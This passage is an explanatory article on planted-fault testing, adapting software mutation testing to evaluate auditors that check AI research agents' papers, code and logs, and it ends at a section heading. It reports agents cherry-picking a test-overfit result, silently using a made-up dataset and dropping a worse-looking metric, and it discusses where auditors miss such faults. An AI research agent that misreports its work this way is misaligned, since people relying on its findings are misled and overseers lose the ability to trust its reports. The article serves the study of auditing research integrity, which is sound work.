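# Planted-fault testing of research integrity in autonomous AI agents

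## Mutation testing and the research faults it would have to detect

Planted-fault testing measures how well an inspection works. Someone puts known defects into a program or document, records where they are, and counts how many the inspectors find. Software engineers have judged tests this way since the 1970s, mostly in a form called mutation testing. It is an open question whether the method carries over to research by AI systems. The defects that matter there are leaked test data, misleading metrics and one-sided reporting, and a program can run normally with all of them present.

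A research agent is an AI system that plans, runs and writes up experiments with little or no human help. Anyone who relies on one will want some check on its work, such as a colleague who reads the finished paper or a second model that goes through the code and logs. If the check passes a hundred projects in a row, the projects may all be sound, or the check may be missing their faults. The verdicts alone cannot show which, because nobody has a list of the true faults to compare them against. Planting faults makes it possible to test the check, because the planted faults, at least, are known.

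### From a program to its mutants

Programmers face the same problem on a smaller scale. A test suite is a set of inputs, each paired with the output the program should give. When every test passes, the program may be correct, or the tests may be too weak to expose its faults. A common first measure is statement coverage, the share of the program's statements (in practice, its lines) that the tests execute. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, describe it as a relatively weak criterion, since the same line can work on one input and fail on another. The astronomer Barnes (2026) writes in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* that tests confirm what code does but do not prove that wrong code would fail them.

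Mutation testing goes after this gap by making wrong code and running the tests on it.

1. The tester starts with the original program and a test suite that it passes.
2. The tester picks some mutation operators, which are rules for making one kind of small change. An operator that swaps comparison signs, to take an example from Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, turns "if x equals y" into "if x does not equal y".
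3. A tool applies one operator at one place and saves the result as a separate copy, the mutant. It does this again wherever an operator fits.
4. The tool runs the test suite on every mutant.
5. If at least one test now gives a different result, the suite has caught the mutant (testers say "killed"). Otherwise the mutant has survived.

Take a shop that gives 10% off any order of 100 dollars or more, with all totals in whole dollars:

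```
def price(total):
    if total >= 100:
        total = total * 0.9
    return total
```

The programmer writes two tests, one checking that an order of 200 costs 180 and the other that an order of 50 costs 50. Together they execute every line and take both branches of the "if", so coverage is complete. Three mutants show how little complete coverage guarantees.

| Mutant | Change | Order of 200 (should be 180) | Order of 50 (should be 50) | Result |
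|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 0.9 becomes 0.8 | 160 | 50 | caught |
| Boundary | >= becomes > | 180 | 50 | survived |
| Threshold | 100 becomes 120 | 180 | 50 | survived |

The suite catches one of the three mutants. The programmer can tell from the two survivors that the suite has no test near the threshold, and adds one that expects an order of exactly 100 to cost 90. The boundary mutant and the threshold mutant both charge 100 for that order, so the suite now catches all three.

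The mutation score puts a number on this:

mutation score = mutants caught ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

An equivalent mutant is one whose change makes no difference to what the program does. Replace "total >= 100" with "total > 99" and, for whole-dollar amounts, the shop charges every customer the same as before. No test can catch that mutant and none should. Left in the count, it would hold the improved suite at three out of four for ever, and the programmer would go looking for a weakness that isn't there. Shu and colleagues cite estimates that between 4% and 39% of mutants in real software are equivalent, and no general procedure can pick them all out, because deciding whether two arbitrary programs behave alike is a problem that computer scientists have proved undecidable. Somebody has to look. (What counts as "no difference" in a research project is harder still.)

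The score also depends on the original program being correct. The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) describes a small program for converting line endings between operating systems, which one of its authors used regularly and believed to be correct. A mutant with one statement deleted unexpectedly survived a test file with mixed line endings. The original already mishandled such files in the same way, so the two outputs matched. Comparing a mutant's output with the original's shows only whether they differ. To know which output is correct, a tester needs an independent expected answer, called an oracle.

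Hamidi and colleagues build this into their definitions. A test *triggers* a fault when the faulty program's output differs from the correct program's output. It *detects* the fault only if the test's expected answer exposes the difference. The distinction matters for research too, because a reviewer can rerun a faulty script and see the inflated number it prints without noticing that anything is wrong.

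### Two assumptions

The shop uses the rate mutant to find out whether its tests would catch the bugs its programmers really make. A high mutation score is evidence of that only under two assumptions. Both go back to *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978), the article that set out the method.

The first, now called the competent programmer hypothesis, is that competent programmers write programs that are nearly right. *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (Stein, Herbold and colleagues, 2021) quotes the 1978 article's claim that programmers "create programs that are close to being correct". If so, real bugs are usually small departures from a correct program, and small edits imitate them fairly well.

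For larger bugs, the coupling hypothesis holds that tests which catch simple faults will also catch most complex ones. The reason given in *Fault-Based Testing* is that a complex fault amounts to several simple ones together, so a test that catches one of them will catch the complex fault unless the others mask that one's effect.

Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, wrote both assumptions down exactly, and the notation shows what each one buys. Let P be the program, f the function it is supposed to compute, and Φ the set of all programs "close" to P. The competent programmer hypothesis then says that either P computes f or some program in Φ does. Now suppose a set of test inputs D meets two conditions:

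- P(x) = f(x) for every x in D;
- every program Q in Φ either is equivalent to P or gives a different output from P on at least one x in D.

It follows that P is correct. If it were not, some other program Q in Φ would compute f. Q would not be equivalent to P, so D would contain an input on which they differ. But P(x) = f(x) for every x in D, and Q(x) = f(x) everywhere, so P and Q agree on all of D, which is a contradiction.

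Φ contains far too many programs to run them all, so a tester can only try a much smaller set μ of mutants, the programs a single edit away from P. Coupling is the claim that inputs which distinguish P from every program in μ also distinguish it from every program in Φ. Budd and colleagues proved this for some very simple kinds of program. For other kinds it is an empirical claim, which Stein and colleagues regard as well supported for bugs that people write, but Hamidi and colleagues found that it fails for bugs that language models write.

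Applied to research, the competent programmer hypothesis would be that a competent researcher's flawed project is a few edits away from a sound one. This is plausible when the flaw is a wrong line in the code that splits the data, but less so when the project set out to measure the wrong thing, because no small edit would fix that.

### Seeded bugs and radar screens

The idea of planting bugs in programs is older than mutation testing. In *The Psychology of Computer Programming*, written in 1969, Weinberg (1971) proposed a system that would insert random errors into a program, keep a hidden record of each one, and leave the programmer to find them. This was called "bebugging", and the idea came from radar surveillance. Operators did not stay alert when they watched a screen for eight hours for unidentified aircraft that almost never came, so SAGE, the American air-defence system of the time,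 added artificial aircraft to the screen. Because the system had a record of which aircraft were artificial, it could also keep an estimate of how well each operator was doing.

Weinberg mainly wanted to train and motivate programmers, who would search harder once they knew that their program contained errors someone else had planted. In 1972 Harlan Mills of IBM used the same count to estimate how many real bugs remained. The reasoning is that if testers have found half of the seeded bugs, they have probably found about half of the real ones.

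*Fault-Based Testing* compares this to counting fish. Wildlife officers release 1,000 tagged chub into a lake, and fishermen later report catching 50 tagged and 300 untagged chub. The fishermen caught one in twenty of the tagged chub, so they presumably caught one in twenty of the untagged chub too, which means the lake holds about 6,000 untagged chub. This method is sound for chub, but using the same ratio to count trout would give the wrong number unless trout are exactly as easy to catch. Likewise, the ratio for seeded bugs applies to real bugs only if both are equally easy to find. Weinberg had already conceded that nobody can imitate a real bug as well as a radar engineer can imitate an aircraft.

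Seeding and mutation testing evaluate different things. A seeded program typically contains many bugs at once, and testers use the number found to grade the person looking for them or to estimate how many remain. A mutant contains one fault, planted according to a stated rule, and testers use the result to grade the test suite. Mutation has an advantage for testing research agents: because each fault's type and location are recorded, a missed fault points to the particular kind of fault being overlooked.

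### Research agents and their records

In late 2026, scientists use coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex to write analysis code and draw figures. Barnes observes that writing the code is ceasing to be the slow part, because an agent produces thousands of working lines in minutes, while convincing a human that they are right can take days or weeks. Other systems do the whole research process, from question to manuscript. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two of these, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. They note that papers from such systems, with varying amounts of human help, had already passed peer review at workshops of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and at the main meeting of ACL, its counterpart for language research.

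A project of this kind produces a research record, which consists of the paper, code, logs, data and results, including runs that the paper leaves out. In planted-fault testing, this record replaces the program, and an auditor, meaning any person, program or model that inspects the record, replaces the test suite. A mutation operator might be "add test rows to the training set". *Tampered ML* (2026) already applies the idea to research designs by pairing a faithful account of a published experiment with a copy that contains one planted flaw.

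The analogy with mutation testing fails on false alarms. A test suite passes the original program by construction, so it cannot wrongly flag it, but an auditor can wrongly flag a sound project. An auditor who declared every project faulty would catch every planted fault but be useless. Auditors must therefore also review clean controls, which are unaltered records mixed in among the mutants, and the share of controls they wrongly flag must be reported alongside the mutation score.

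### Three research faults

Luo and colleagues worked on machine-learning research, where a model learns from a training set. The researcher uses a validation set to make choices and keeps a test set aside until the end to measure how the model performs on data it has never seen.

**Data leakage** occurs when information from the test set gets into training or development, so the final score partly measures memory. To create an example, Luo and colleagues took a finished agent project and changed the data-splitting code so that the training set included the test set. The method is no better, but its score is likely to rise, and the paper can read exactly as it would with a proper split. Less obvious forms of leakage include using the test rows to choose which features the model sees or to tune its settings.

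**Metric misuse** means reporting a measure of success because it makes the result look better, instead of one that fits the question. Luo and colleagues built a task in which it would be easy to spot. Agents had to classify sequences of coloured shapes, and the instructions defined two kinds of accuracy, one giving more weight to sequences with many different shapes and the other to those with many different colours. Neither measure suited the task better than the other. The experimenters then mislabelled 30% of the test sequences that had the greatest variety of shapes, and a simple baseline classifier scored 68.0% by the shape measure and 71.5% by the colour measure. An agent that saw both scores and reported only the 71.5% because it was higher would be misusing the metric.

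**Cherry-picking** is reporting the runs, datasets, results or random seeds that look best without disclosing the rest. A random seed is an arbitrary starting number that makes two runs of the same method come out slightly differently. If ten runs differ only by seed, and their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the best run will on average score about one and a half points above the mean. In a field where papers compete over single points, reporting only that run can make a new method look better than existing ones when it isn't.

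Luo and colleagues gave the selection step of The AI Scientist v2 five candidate projects to choose from, and reversed the test scores so that the candidate with the worst training and validation figures had the best test score. The system picked that candidate in 49% of 200 trials, and never picked it when the scores were left unchanged. A result chosen this way has been fitted to the test set, and Luo and colleagues liken the practice to training on test data. Because this kind of cherry-picking is so close to leakage, anyone who plants faults will need a rule for telling them apart. A workable rule is to classify each fault by where the evidence is found, since leakage shows in the code that handles the data and cherry-picking shows in the difference between what the logs contain and what the paper reports.

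### Fault and motive

As the name of a fault, "cherry-picking" describes only the record, although in ordinary speech it is an accusation. The same record can result from error, negligence or deceit. For example, the same training file, with test rows in it, could be produced in three ways. The agent's code may have removed duplicates with reasonable care but missed a few that were formatted differently, which is an error. The agent may never have looked for duplicates, though any careful researcher would have, which is negligence. Or it may have added the rows to raise the score and then written that the split was clean, which is deceit.

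Logs sometimes help to show whether a fault came from negligence or from an attempt to get a better score. In one run, Agent Laboratory made up a synthetic dataset although it had a real one, and the paper did not mention this. The reason given in the logs was faster training or prototyping. The system reported 66% accuracy, below the 70% it had been told was the best known. The paper would still have misled readers about what the experiment was, but nothing here looks like an attempt to get a better score, so negligence seems the better word.

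The metric experiment shows that a single record can badly mislead an auditor. When the experimenters listed the shape measure first and arranged the noise so that it came out higher, Agent Laboratory reported the shape measure alone in all ten runs. An auditor who saw only one of those papers would have good grounds to suspect that the system had chosen the measure because it looked better. But when the experimenters reversed the noise so that the shape measure came out lower, the system still reported it alone in all ten runs. It was following the order of the list, and according to the logs it had chosen the measure at the planning stage, before there were any results. Luo and colleagues concluded that they had no evidence of intentional misuse. However, when the colour measure was listed first and the noise lowered its score, the system dropped it and reported only the better-looking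 shape measure in three runs out of ten. Three runs are too few to establish a motive, though deliberate selection of the better result would produce the same pattern.

A planted fault is not evidence of the agent's motives, because the experimenter put it there. An auditor who catches it has shown an ability to detect the defect, and would presumably have caught the same rows in the same training set regardless of who had added them or why. Evidence about motives has to come from situations in which the agent itself makes the choice and someone has varied what it stands to gain, as with the two orders of the list.

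## How a fault is planted in a research project

Where an experimenter puts a fault determines what the test measures. Suppose the fault is 200 test rows in a training file. The experimenter can add them to a project an agent has already finished, or to the files an agent receives before it starts. The experimenter can also add nothing, leave the test rows where the agent can reach them, and watch what it does.

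### Three placements

The mutation score for faults planted in a finished record measures the auditor, not the research agent, because the agent had done its work before the experimenter touched the project. An auditor could catch 90% of the planted faults whether the agent leaks test data every week or never does. A different auditor would get a different score on the same projects. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) relies on this to measure how much an auditor gains from seeing the trace of the research. Coding agents look for corrupted claims in research agents' reports, once with the trace and once with the report alone, while the reports and the corruptions stay the same.

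Planting a fault in the materials tests whether the agent notices and reports it. An agent that receives the bad training file may not check it. It may find the bad rows, remove them and mention this in the paper. It may also remove them without reporting it, or note them in its logs and train on them anyway. The experimenter needs the logs to tell these cases apart, but cannot use them to distinguish an agent that noticed the rows and wrote nothing down from one that never checked.

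Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, built 140 faulty tables that could be planted in a research project. Each table has 120 rows from a physical-science dataset, a card that explains the columns, and one fault, such as mixed units, two swapped columns or 12 duplicated rows. Dong gave the tables to auditors, not to research agents. The main model auditor read every table four times and missed the fault in all 20 tables with duplicated rows, although a short program finds such rows at once. A research agent that reads its data without running any checks would probably miss them too.

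Agents are more likely to notice faulty materials when the fault hurts their results. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which two agents trained a chatbot with supplied code. The code had an accidental bug that sometimes rewarded empty or punctuation-only replies. The chatbot scored about 0.62 before training, but the first trained versions that the two agents tested scored 0.13 and 0.44, so both agents had good reason to look for a cause. Leaked test rows raise the score, so they give an agent no such reason to investigate.

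A planted opportunity measures the agent's own conduct. The experimenter sets up a sound project in which a shortcut would improve the result, for instance by putting the labelled test file in the working folder and asking for an accuracy that honest training rarely reaches. If test rows then turn up in the training set, the agent put them there. Luo and colleagues planted an opportunity of this kind by offering two accuracy measures and making one look worse.

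Faulty materials and planted opportunities are hard to tell apart. If an agent finds duplicates in its data, sees that they raise the score and keeps them, that choice is evidence about its conduct, even if the experimenter only wanted to know whether it would look. It helps to write down before the run which outcomes will count as a failure to notice and which as a bad choice.

### Making a mutant of a finished record

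Most published studies plant faults in finished records, perhaps because this takes the least work. One finished project can yield dozens of faulty versions. The full procedure has six steps.

1. The experimenter chooses a clean run, meaning a finished project with no known fault whose code still produces the reported numbers.
2. The experimenter applies one mutation operator at one place.
3. The changed code runs again, on the same data and software and with the same random seeds.
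4. The experimenter regenerates everything that depends on the change, which includes the logs, the result files, the tables and every sentence that quotes a number.
5. The fault goes into an answer key that the auditor never sees.
6. The experimenter keeps the original project as the mutant's clean twin.

Choosing a clean run is hard because nobody can certify that an agent's project has no faults. Dong kept the projects very small. Each began as a short program that had passed numerical tests written by scientists, and its script had to reproduce its own run log byte for byte before any auditor saw it. *Tampered ML* shows a model the original and the altered design side by side, so the original only has to be sounder than the copy on the point that the edit changes. That standard is too low for an auditor who sees one record at a time, because such an auditor could flag an unaltered record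 for a fault that was there from the start.

Limiting the change to one fault also takes some care, especially when a language model does the editing. *MLIRBench* (2026), a benchmark built from altered compiler programs, reports that one common failure was changing more of the program than the chosen rule called for. In the pipeline behind *Tampered ML*, a model first writes down the flaw it will introduce, then edits the text in a separate step. The designs are about 1,050 words long, and the median edit changes 2% of that.

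The answer key has to let somebody else reconstruct the mutant and judge whether an auditor's complaint matches it. *MLIRBench* stores the rule, the program before and after the change, the random seed, and the errors from failed attempts. *EduPluginBench* (2026), which plants faults in educational software, also keeps each unaltered parent together with its digest, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, so that anyone can confirm that the parent is still the same file. For a research project, an entry might look like this:

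```
parent:       run 017, digest 9f3c...
operator:     add test rows to the training set
location:     prepare_data.py, line 41
size:         200 of 1,000 test rows
effect:       reported accuracy 0.80 -> 0.84
regenerated:  model, logs, results file, main table, abstract
evidence:     rows that occur in both train.csv and test.csv
```

The last line matters most during scoring because it records what the evidence is. An auditor may flag this project because the abstract sounds boastful, and without that line a hurried scorer could count this as finding the planted fault.

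The clean twin should go through the same regeneration as the mutant. If a language model rewrites the mutant's abstract to fit the new number while the twin keeps the original agent's wording, an auditor could learn to recognise the rewriting and score well without finding any faults.

### Why the code has to run again

If an experimenter plants leakage by changing only the line that splits the data, the log and the paper will no longer match the code. Suppose the clean run trained on 8,000 rows and reported an accuracy of 0.80. The edited code trains on 8,200 rows and produces an accuracy of 0.84, but the log still gives 8,000 rows and the paper still gives 0.80. The experimenter has unintentionally planted an inconsistency as well as the leakage. An auditor who compares row counts or runs the code will flag the project without having considered leakage, and this will still be scored as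 catching the planted fault.

Dong measured how easy inconsistencies are to catch. Each of 74 small projects had a program, a run log, a results file and a one-paragraph report, and Dong made a faulty copy of each. In 49 copies the files were inconsistent, for example because two digits were swapped in the report. In the other 25, Dong wrote the same wrong number into the log, the results and the report. A simple checking program then compared each reported number with its stated source. It flagged all 49 inconsistent copies and none of the other 25.

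In those 25 copies, the wrong number still did not match the code. A model auditor flagged 23 of them, usually by working out the correct result from the code. In one case it calculated 1 where the report gave 1000. Running the code would also have exposed nearly all of the copies. A leakage mutant made with a fresh run has no such mismatch, because rerunning its code gives the same 0.84. To catch the fault, the auditor has to read how the project splits its data and understand why the split is wrong, which is the skill the test is supposed to measure.

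When Luo and colleagues planted leakage, they made the project partly consistent with it by altering the logs to match the edited code. Their auditor read the files but ran no code, so this removed the most obvious clue. An auditor able to run code might still catch the fault if the reported score came from the clean split, because a rerun could produce a different score.

Experimenters also plant inconsistencies by accident. In a pilot of Dong's study, the projects had no script for the run that the report described. The auditor correctly objected to this in projects that Dong had intended to be clean. Dong added the missing script, threw away the pilot's readings and began again.

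Some faults, however, require the project's files to disagree. If an agent's report misstates what its logs contain, for example, regenerating the report from the logs would remove the fault. The experimenter should therefore update everything the fault would have changed had it arisen naturally, and nothing else. Extra training rows would have changed the model, its score and the paper, so all three need updating. If the fault is a decision to report only the best of ten runs, the paper should change, but the logs of the other nine runs should stay as they are.

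### Operators for leakage, metric misuse and cherry-picking

Someone planting leakage can start from a list that Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan compiled in 2023. They collected cases of leakage from 17 scientific fields and sorted them into eight types, which fall into three groups. In the first, the project never properly separated its training data from its test data. In the second, the model used a feature that it should not have had. In the third, the test set did not represent the cases that the claim was about. They drew up the list to help researchers avoid leakage, but nearly every type on it can be rewritten as an instruction for causing it.

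Mutation operators also exist for machine-learning code. DeepMutation, which Lei Ma and colleagues introduced in 2018, repeats, removes, shuffles or mislabels some of the training data, or removes a layer from the network, and then retrains the model. Most of these changes make the model worse, and a tester catches them because accuracy drops. Testing research integrity instead requires operators that make the result look better than it is. Sometimes the same edit can have either effect, depending on where it comes in the code. For example, repeating some rows before a random split causes leakage by putting copies on both sides of the split, while repeating training rows after the split only gives them more weight in training.

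| Fault | Operator | What has to run again | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Add test rows to the training set | Training and scoring | Rows present in both sets |
| Leakage | Duplicate rows before a random split | Training and scoring | Repeated rows in the data file |
| Leakage | Choose features, or compute scaling constants, on all rows before the split | Training and scoring | Order of steps in the code |
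| Leakage | Add a feature that gives away the answer, such as a drug prescribed only for the disease the model should predict | Training and scoring | Meaning of the column |
| Leakage | Replace a split by patient or by date with a random one | Training and scoring | Splitting code; patient numbers or dates |
| Metric misuse | Report plain accuracy when one class is rare | Scoring | Class counts and scoring code |
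| Metric misuse | Replace the planned metric with one that came out higher | Scoring | Plan and logs compared with the paper |
| Metric misuse | Leave out the items that the model failed to answer | Scoring | Number of items scored |
| Cherry-picking | Report the best seed and drop the others | Nothing | Run logs compared with the paper |
| Cherry-picking | Drop the dataset on which the method did worst | Nothing | Result files compared with the paper |
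| Cherry-picking | Leave crashed or timed-out runs out of the count | Averages only | Job list compared with the number of runs reported |

The column on what has to run again shows roughly how much work each mutant takes. A leakage mutant requires a full training run, which may take days for a large model. A metric mutant takes minutes if the project saved its predictions, and a cherry-picking mutant takes little more than some rewriting. An experimenter with limited resources will drift towards the mutants that take the least work, so it helps to set the number of each kind in advance.

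The mix of faults can also be uneven when a language model chooses them. In *Tampered ML*, where a model proposed the flaws, 20.5% of the 1,858 altered designs have a confounded comparison, meaning that something else changed along with the thing under test. Only 2.8% have data leakage. Perhaps the model rarely proposed leakage, or perhaps leakage was too easy to spot, since the benchmark's makers removed items that several models had solved. A score averaged over that collection would give almost no information about how well an auditor finds leaks.

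Each operator in the table can be applied by rule, but only to a record that has the parts it edits. *Bounded Loops* (2026) had this problem with 69 automated agent tasks, each with a checker that decides when the work is done. Only 13 of the tasks produced any Python code, so operators that edit program syntax would have missed the other 56. The operators were therefore matched to file type, and they edit the structure of JSON data, the text and headings of Markdown documents, and the rows and columns of CSV tables. Research records contain a similar mixture of file types.

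*Bounded Loops* has a second set of mutants, written by an independent agent. The agent saw only the stated purpose of the task and not the checker, so it could not pick faults it knew the checker would catch or miss. On one task where the mechanical operators could produce nothing useful, the agent's mutants exposed four defects. Mechanical operators are easier to repeat and count, but planting a convincing fault such as a badly chosen metric requires understanding what the project was trying to measure.

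### How much each fault changes the result

The experimenter should work out how far each planted fault moves the reported result, because missing a fault that changes the result by ten points does more harm than missing one that changes it by a tenth of a point.

Start with leakage. Let *a* be the model's true accuracy on items it has never seen, and let *q* be the share of test items that it has memorised from the training set. The model gets all the memorised items right, and it gets the rest right at its usual rate:

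reported accuracy = q + (1 − q)a

If a model's true accuracy is *a* = 0.80 and it has memorised a fraction *q* = 0.20 of the test, its score is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.84. The score rises by only four points because the model would have answered most of the memorised items correctly anyway. In general the gain is *q*(1 − *a*), so the same leakage adds ten points to a model with a true accuracy of 50%, but only one point to a model at 95%.

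The formula assumes that the memorised items are no easier or harder than the others, and that *q* counts only items the model has memorised. Copying an item into the training set does not guarantee that the model memorises it. If the experimenter duplicates rows before a random split that sends 80% of the data to training, the copy of a test row will land in the test set about a fifth of the time. About a quarter of the test rows therefore need a copy to reach *q* = 0.20, even if the model memorises everything it sees.

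A larger leak can make the fault too easy to spot. Copying the whole test set into the training set, as Luo and colleagues did in their edited code, would push the test score of a model that memorises well towards 100%, and most auditors would be suspicious before opening any files. With a *q* of 0.20, they have to look at the data to find the leak.

Metric misuse works differently, because the model and its predictions stay the same. Suppose a test for a disease covers 1,000 people, of whom 950 are healthy and 50 are ill. A program that always answers "healthy" is right 950 times, so its accuracy is 95%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy within each class. The program is correct for all of the healthy people and none of the ill ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as tossing a coin. A useful model that is correct for 90% of the people in each group scores 90% on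 both measures. A paper that reports only plain accuracy would rank the program above this model, even though the program finds none of the ill people and the model finds 90% of them.

How much there is to gain from the wrong metric depends on the model. If *p* is the share of cases in the common class, and the model is right on a share *r₁* of the common cases and *r₂* of the rare ones, then

accuracy − balanced accuracy = (p − ½)(r₁ − r₂)

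The effect is 0.45 × 1, or 45 points, for the program that always answers "healthy". It is zero for the useful model, because that model does equally well on both classes. If a project's model does about equally well on both classes, this operator changes little besides the name of the metric, so the experimenter has to calculate the effect for each project before calling the result a fault.

For cherry-picking, the gain comes from luck. With ten seeds, as in the earlier example, the best run lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the standard deviation is 0.8 points, reporting only that run adds about 1.2 points. The first few extra runs bring most of the benefit: the expected gain is about 0.5 points for the best of two, 0.9 for the best of five and 1.5 for the best of twenty. These are averages over many projects. For any one mutant, the experimenter has the ten scores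 and can find the actual gain by subtracting their mean from the best one.

An experimenter can use these formulas to match different kinds of faults by size. For the model with a true accuracy of 80%, a leak that covers 6% of the test items adds 1.2 points, the same as picking the best of ten runs. If an auditor then catches the leak but misses the cherry-picking, it is not because the leak inflated the score more. He, Liu and Chen (2026), in *From Prose to Properties*, controlled size more directly by shifting numbers in reported tables until the paper's claim became false, sometimes by a single unit in the last printed digit.

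### Faults of omission

To plant cherry-picking, the experimenter removes results from the paper. The clean version reports ten runs and their average, while the faulty version reports one run and leaves out the sentence that mentioned the other nine. A project that ran its method only once has no other runs to omit, so the experimenter may first have to add nine to the clean version.

Most software mutants replace something right with something wrong, as with the changed discount in the shop example. Some operators delete a statement instead, but a test can still catch the deletion because the test contains the output that the complete program should give. A research record often has no equivalent to that expected output, so a reader of a paper that reports one good run may have no way to tell from the paper that there should have been ten.

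*What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (Waks and Glocker, 2026) gives an example of how a fault can arise without any lying. A study has 24 planned runs, and 20 of them finish. An auditor who reads only those 20 results may find them consistent. But if the agent solved the task in 12 runs, the paper will report a success rate of 60%, when the rate over all 24 planned runs is 50%. Retries can inflate the rate in the same way if a run that failed twice and then worked is recorded as a single success.

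In another test, eighteen language models judged eight pairs of study packages, with every package judged separately. Each pair contained a clean version and a copy with one planted fault. Six of the faults left a visible contradiction, such as unequal training budgets for two methods being compared, and 16 to 18 models flagged each of these. The other two were omissions. Only two models flagged the package with no description of how the data had been split, and only one flagged the package with a missing results file.

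This does not quite mean that the models were fooled, because none of them called either of the two incomplete packages clean. They had been told to abstain if a package held too little information, and in 33 of the 36 judgments on those packages they abstained or the call failed. Waks and Glocker argue that abstaining may well be the right answer. Two identical packages could both lack a file that one study's approved plan required and the other's made optional. Only the first package would be faulty, but no auditor, however capable, could tell from the contents which one it was. A simple program that had the approved plans caught all eight faults, but it also knew which rule to check in each case, so the result does not show how much of its success came from the plans.

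Some deletions are easy to catch because a fixed format requires the missing text. Liu and colleagues planted five faults in each of 23 structured research packages, 115 in all, and did not give the auditor the list. Four of the five operators used to create the faults add or rewrite a claim or an experiment. The fifth deletes the line that states what result would disprove a claim. Since the format requires that line for every claim, a program can detect the deletion without understanding the research. A paper written in ordinary prose has no such required lines, so omitting a run leaves no visible gap.

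An experimenter who plants cherry-picking by reporting one run out of ten has to decide how thoroughly to delete the other nine. If they disappear from the paper but stay in the logs, an auditor with access to the logs can count them. If they disappear from the logs too, the auditor has to work from indirect evidence, such as a plan that lists ten seeds, a gap in the job numbers or a computing bill ten times too large for one run. An experimenter who removes that evidence too has planted a fault that no auditor can catch, and missing it should not count against the auditor's score.

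## What makes a planted fault valid

A mutant distorts the score if no auditor could find the fault, if the change isn't a fault at all, or if clumsy editing reveals the change to an auditor that has understood nothing about the research. A planted fault should meet five requirements before anyone scores an auditor on it.

1. The change is a real fault. It makes a difference, and no competent researcher would defend it. People who know the field have to judge this.
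2. It matters to the project's conclusion. Running the project with and without the fault shows how much.
3. An auditor can find it from the evidence supplied. The experimenter can check by giving someone the answer key and asking them to point to the proof.
4. Nothing except the fault shows that somebody edited the record. If the experimenter hides the faulty passage and the numbers that depend on it, an auditor should only be able to guess which record is the mutant and which is its clean twin.
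5. It resembles the faults that research agents commit. Checking this takes a collection of natural faults for comparison.

### Why equivalence is harder to settle in research

In code, a single test can prove that a mutant is not equivalent to the original program. *SWE-Mutation* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) relied on this to check bugs that an AI agent planted in real open-source programs. Each program came with tests that fail on a known bug and pass once it is fixed. A mutant counted only if it passed syntax or compilation checks and then failed at least one of those tests. Testers have only partial methods for proving that a mutant is equivalent. Shu and colleagues list compiler optimisation as one such method. If a compiler turns the original and the mutant into the same machine code, they must behave the same.

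In research, checking whether a change alters the result doesn't establish whether the change is a fault. A new random seed usually changes the accuracy a little but is not a fault. Almost no mutant of a research project is therefore equivalent in the programmer's sense of leaving the output unchanged. An unchanged result also proves little, because a leak can be bad practice even if it adds nothing to the score on one dataset.

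| | Result stays about the same | Result changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Procedure is defensible** | Equivalent change, such as a new seed | Alternative choice, such as a median in place of a mean |
| **Procedure is unsound** | Bad practice that did no harm here, such as a leak that adds nothing | Clear fault, such as a leak that adds four points |

Planted changes that are alternative design choices cause the most disagreement. In one pair of designs from *Tampered ML*, the altered design left failed cases out of a win rate. A model called this exclusion a red flag when it read the original design first, but praised it for isolating the effect under study when it read the altered design first. Human experts also disagree about such choices, and rerunning the experiment would not settle their disagreement.

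It helps to define equivalence relative to a claim. A change is equivalent if the project supports the claim equally well with or without it. Suppose the paper claims that its model beats an older method, and the leak raises the model's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.84. If the older method scores 0.82, the leak reverses the conclusion. If it scores 0.75, the new model wins either way and the leak doesn't affect that claim, though a claim that the model is 84% accurate would still be false. The answer key should therefore name the claim that each fault undermines.

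### The same leak on different data

Choosing features on all rows before the split can change a result much more than computing scaling constants on all rows, even though the two mistakes look alike in code. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) compares leaky and clean versions of the same analyses on eight datasets, using AUC, where guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100. Leaky scaling never moved the average by more than 0.17 points in either direction. Leaky feature selection added 5.11 points on one dataset and 0.00 on another.

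The largest gain came from target encoding, which replaces a category, such as a person's occupation, with the average outcome for that category. If the average includes the test rows, their outcomes leak into training. The leak added 9.79 points on one dataset and 0.01 on another. An experimenter who planted it in both and counted two leakage mutants would have one serious fault and one that hardly matters.

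*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) found a similar range across 2,047 datasets, from less than half a point of AUC for some kinds of leakage to more than seven points for others at extreme settings. It calls a leak that adds a tenth of a point on average (0.001 AUC) "a theoretical impurity".

Even on a single dataset, the effect of a leak depends on what the model is predicting. In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) predicted people's traits from brain scans and measured success by the correlation between predicted and true values. Choosing features using all participants, including those in the test set, raised the correlation for attention problems from 0.01 to 0.48, so a model with almost no predictive power appeared to have a moderate amount. The same leak added only 0.03 for age,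 which the model already predicted well, with a correlation of 0.80. Another kind of leak, in the correction for background variables, lowered the correlations.

Rosenblatt and colleagues nonetheless call leakage "always an incorrect practice", which is reasonable even when the score does not change. When members of the same family were in both the training and test sets, the scores hardly changed, but the weights that the model gave to different brain connections did. Leakage could therefore lead a paper to wrong conclusions about which connections matter, even if it barely affected the model's accuracy.

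A single rerun is not enough to measure a planted fault's effect. For one trait, in samples of 100 people, family leakage changed the correlation by between −0.34 and +0.25 in single runs. The experimenter should run the clean and faulty versions on the same series of splits and average the differences. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.8 points over ten independent pairs of runs, the standard error of their mean is 0.8/√10, or about 0.25. An average gain of 1.2 points would then be clear, but a gain of 0.3 could easily be noise.

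Leaks that add nothing to the result don't all have to be discarded, since an auditor whose job is to enforce sound practice should flag them. But they need a separate score, because missing one does much less harm than missing a leak that created the finding.

### The gates in Tampered ML

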